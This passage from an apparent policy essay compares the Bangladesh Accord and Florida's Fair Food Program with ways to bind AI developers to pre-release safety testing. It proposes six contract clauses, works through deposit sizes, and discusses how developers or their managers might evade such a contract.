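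Ashwin and her colleagues surveyed 1,500 garment workers at home, where their employers could not listen. Of those in factories under the Accord or the Alliance, 96% felt safe at work and 90% said they could refuse to enter an unsafe building. But none of the 152 managers surveyed reported financial help from buyers. A Clean Clothes Campaign official replied that few factories had asked for it. Rachel Alexander, one of the researchers, said some had kept quiet to avoid damaging their relationship with a buyer. It is much easier for an inspector to check whether a factory has installed a fire door than whether a brand has paid a fair price.

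*Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* estimates that the reaction to the disaster left Bangladesh with 28.3% fewer garment jobs by 2017 than it would otherwise have had. Bossavie and colleagues saw no noticeable fall in total employment. Both could be right if the industry would otherwise have grown quickly, but an estimate this large depends heavily on assumptions about what would have happened without the activism. *The Impact of Accord & Alliance Compliance Measures on RMG Firm Performance* (Hossain, Iqbal and Chowdhury, 2025) found higher labour productivity at individual firms but no significant gain in profit.

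The clearest evidence that pressure from buyers works comes from *Multinational enforcement of labor law*, an experiment by the economist Laura Boudreau. She worked with multinational buyers to enforce a Bangladeshi law on safety committees in 41 factories, which she chose at random from a group of 84. Those factories complied better with the law and did better on measures of safety than the other 43. The experiment tested only this requirement, and none of these studies estimates how many deaths the Accord prevented.

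The agreement has been renewed several times. Bangladesh's High Court threatened to close the Accord's Dhaka office, and in June 2020 a new body, whose board also includes factory owners, took over the inspections. An international agreement followed in 2021. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Binding Safety Accords Transform Death Traps into Safe Factories* emphasises that the new agreement kept the brands' promises legally enforceable. A programme in Pakistan began in 2023, and by September 2026 the International Accord had 300 signatories.

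However, Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* (2026) reports that hundreds of Bangladeshi factories still had outstanding hazards in August 2026, and the current Bangladesh agreement was due to expire that December. Brands can also leave when their term ends. FashionUnited's *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord* (2026) reports that the two companies did not renew their membership of the Pakistani programme, although inspectors had found that some of their suppliers had lockable gates that could trap workers.

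### Tomatoes in Florida

The Fair Food Program uses the same kind of pressure on farms. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation in Florida, campaigned for years against restaurant chains and supermarkets that bought cheap tomatoes. Taco Bell's owner agreed to the coalition's demands in 2005 after a four-year boycott, and most of Florida's tomato growers joined the programme around 2011.

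Buyers such as McDonald's and Walmart sign contracts with the Coalition. They pay a small premium for tomatoes, which growers pass on to workers, and they must stop buying from any grower that the programme suspends for breaking its code of conduct. A separate council audits the farms, interviews a large share of the workers and runs a 24-hour complaint line. Forced labour brings automatic suspension. A suspension hurts a grower immediately because ripe tomatoes must be sold quickly.

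Walmart, which had refused to sign the Bangladesh Accord, joined this programme in 2014. Joining cost a buyer little and gave it some protection against a scandal in its supply chain.

### Who could play these parts for AI

In both programmes, customers promised to stop buying from suppliers that broke the rules, and workers' organisations could take legal action against customers that broke this promise. The Bangladeshi factories did not sign the Accord, but they had to accept inspections to keep their customers. In an AI equivalent, cloud suppliers and large customers would sign a contract with a safety organisation, promising not to use untested models. This could put pressure even on developers that had promised nothing.

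Cloud suppliers could do the most to enforce a promise, because a developer cannot serve a large model without computers. They could refuse to run a developer's new model while still running its older ones. But they would lose a lot of money. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that in eleven months Anthropic made computing deals worth up to $517 billion. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic. A clothing brand could replace one factory with another at a similar price, but a cloud company could not easily replace a customer that size. Existing contracts may also oblige suppliers to provide the computers, and a joint refusal could lead to an antitrust claim.

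Large business customers and governments have less at stake. A bank that refuses an untested model can usually keep using the previous one for a few more weeks. If enough of them refused, an early release would be less profitable, but this would not affect a model the developer uses only internally.

Lenders already write conditions into loans and can demand early repayment when a borrower breaks them. A lender could make the example promise a condition of its loan, and it would have standing to enforce it. But the lender mainly wants its money back, so it might waive the condition if the untested model would bring in billions. Someone else should therefore have to agree to any waiver.

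Employees are the closest equivalent to the garment workers, because they see problems first and are hard to replace. OpenAI's staff forced its board to reverse itself in 2023, but they did so to bring back a chief executive. Many also hold shares that could lose value if a release is delayed, and they have no union with a contractual right to sue over an untested model. An employees' association could sign the contract alongside an outside non-profit, so that an employee with evidence would not have to bring a case alone.

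It is as easy to prove that a test report is missing as that a fire door is missing, but it is harder to prove that a safeguard is weak. But there has been no AI disaster comparable to Rana Plaza. The Hugging Face break-in led developers to offer outsiders more access, but not the power to stop a release.

### Six clauses

These terms would turn the example promise into a contract between a developer, an inspection body and a safety non-profit. The amounts and periods are illustrative.

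1. The developer will not release a model that scores above the agreed level on the agreed danger test, or that has not taken that test, until the named safeguards have passed their own tests and the inspector has confirmed this in writing. Giving the model to a business partner or publishing its files counts as release.
2. The inspector and the non-profit may each enforce this contract without proving that they have lost money. Nobody may change it without the non-profit's consent.
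3. Three arbitrators, named in advance with substitutes, will hear disputes. One of them may order a pause within 48 hours, and all three must rule within 14 days. The developer must wait for the ruling, and must prove that it met the conditions in clause 1.
4. The developer will deposit $1.5 billion with an independent bank before the contract starts. If it releases a model in breach, the money will go to a fund that pays for inspections and compensates victims.
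5. The developer may withdraw after two years' notice. The contract will continue to cover every model whose training began before the notice ran out.
6. The developer will not transfer a covered model, or merge, divide or sell its business, unless the new owner first signs this contract.

The size of the deposit needed depends on how much the company would gain from a breach. If an early release would earn an extra $600 million and managers see an even chance of losing the case, a $1 billion deposit gives the breach an expected cost of $500 million, leaving an expected gain of $100 million. The deposit would have to exceed $1.2 billion to make the early release unprofitable on average.

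A court might refuse to enforce such a large payment as a penalty. American courts generally ask whether the sum was a reasonable estimate of the claimant's loss, a test that is hard to meet when the people at risk are not parties to the contract. Since *Cavendish Square Holding v Makdessi* (2015), English courts have asked whether the sum is out of proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest in performance. A safety non-profit has a much better argument under the English test, so the parties might choose English law.

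The developer could also argue that its directors had no right to give an outsider a veto. In 2024 a Delaware judge struck down much of an agreement that required a company's board to get the founder's approval for many decisions. The state legislature responded by expressly allowing companies to make such agreements with stockholders. A non-profit that owned some of the developer's stock would therefore have a stronger case for enforcing its veto.

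### Three days before a release

The developer has signed all six clauses and plans to release a model on Thursday. The model has crossed the danger threshold, and nobody has tested the safeguards. On Monday the inspector asks for test results, receives none and files a claim. By Wednesday an arbitrator has ordered a pause. If the developer obeys, it can run the tests and release the model once the safeguards pass. The first clause requires the safeguards to pass, so a failed test would not lead to an argument about wording.

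If the managers intend to ignore the arbitrator, the inspector needs a judge, who can fine the company for each day it disobeys and punish executives for contempt. Courts enforce final awards more consistently than emergency orders from arbitrators, so the contract should also let the inspector go straight to court. Even then, a court order cannot retrieve model files that people have already downloaded.

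The managers might decide to break the contract anyway. If they expect an early release to earn $10 billion, the loss of a $1.5 billion deposit will not stop them. They could also try to avoid triggering the contract, either by using the model only internally or by assigning the first test to staff who are bad at drawing out its dangerous abilities. To prevent a weak test, the inspector would have to run it itself.

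A company that plans further ahead has more ways to escape the contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. The notice period prevents a sudden withdrawal, but the developer can give notice now and start training an uncovered model in two years. Unilever got around Ben & Jerry's directors by transferring a business to someone else. The sixth clause forbids a similar transfer, but the contract does not bind a buyer that never signed it. The non-profit might still sue that buyer for knowingly helping to break the contract. The founders could also leave with their best engineers and train a model at a new company. American bankruptcy law can let a company abandon a contract that both sides are still performing, which would leave the non-profit with little more than the deposit and a claim for damages.

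The new company would still need computers. If its cloud supplier had made the kind of promise the fashion brands made, the non-profit could sue the supplier for running the untested model. The non-profit would have nobody to sue if the company had its own data centre.
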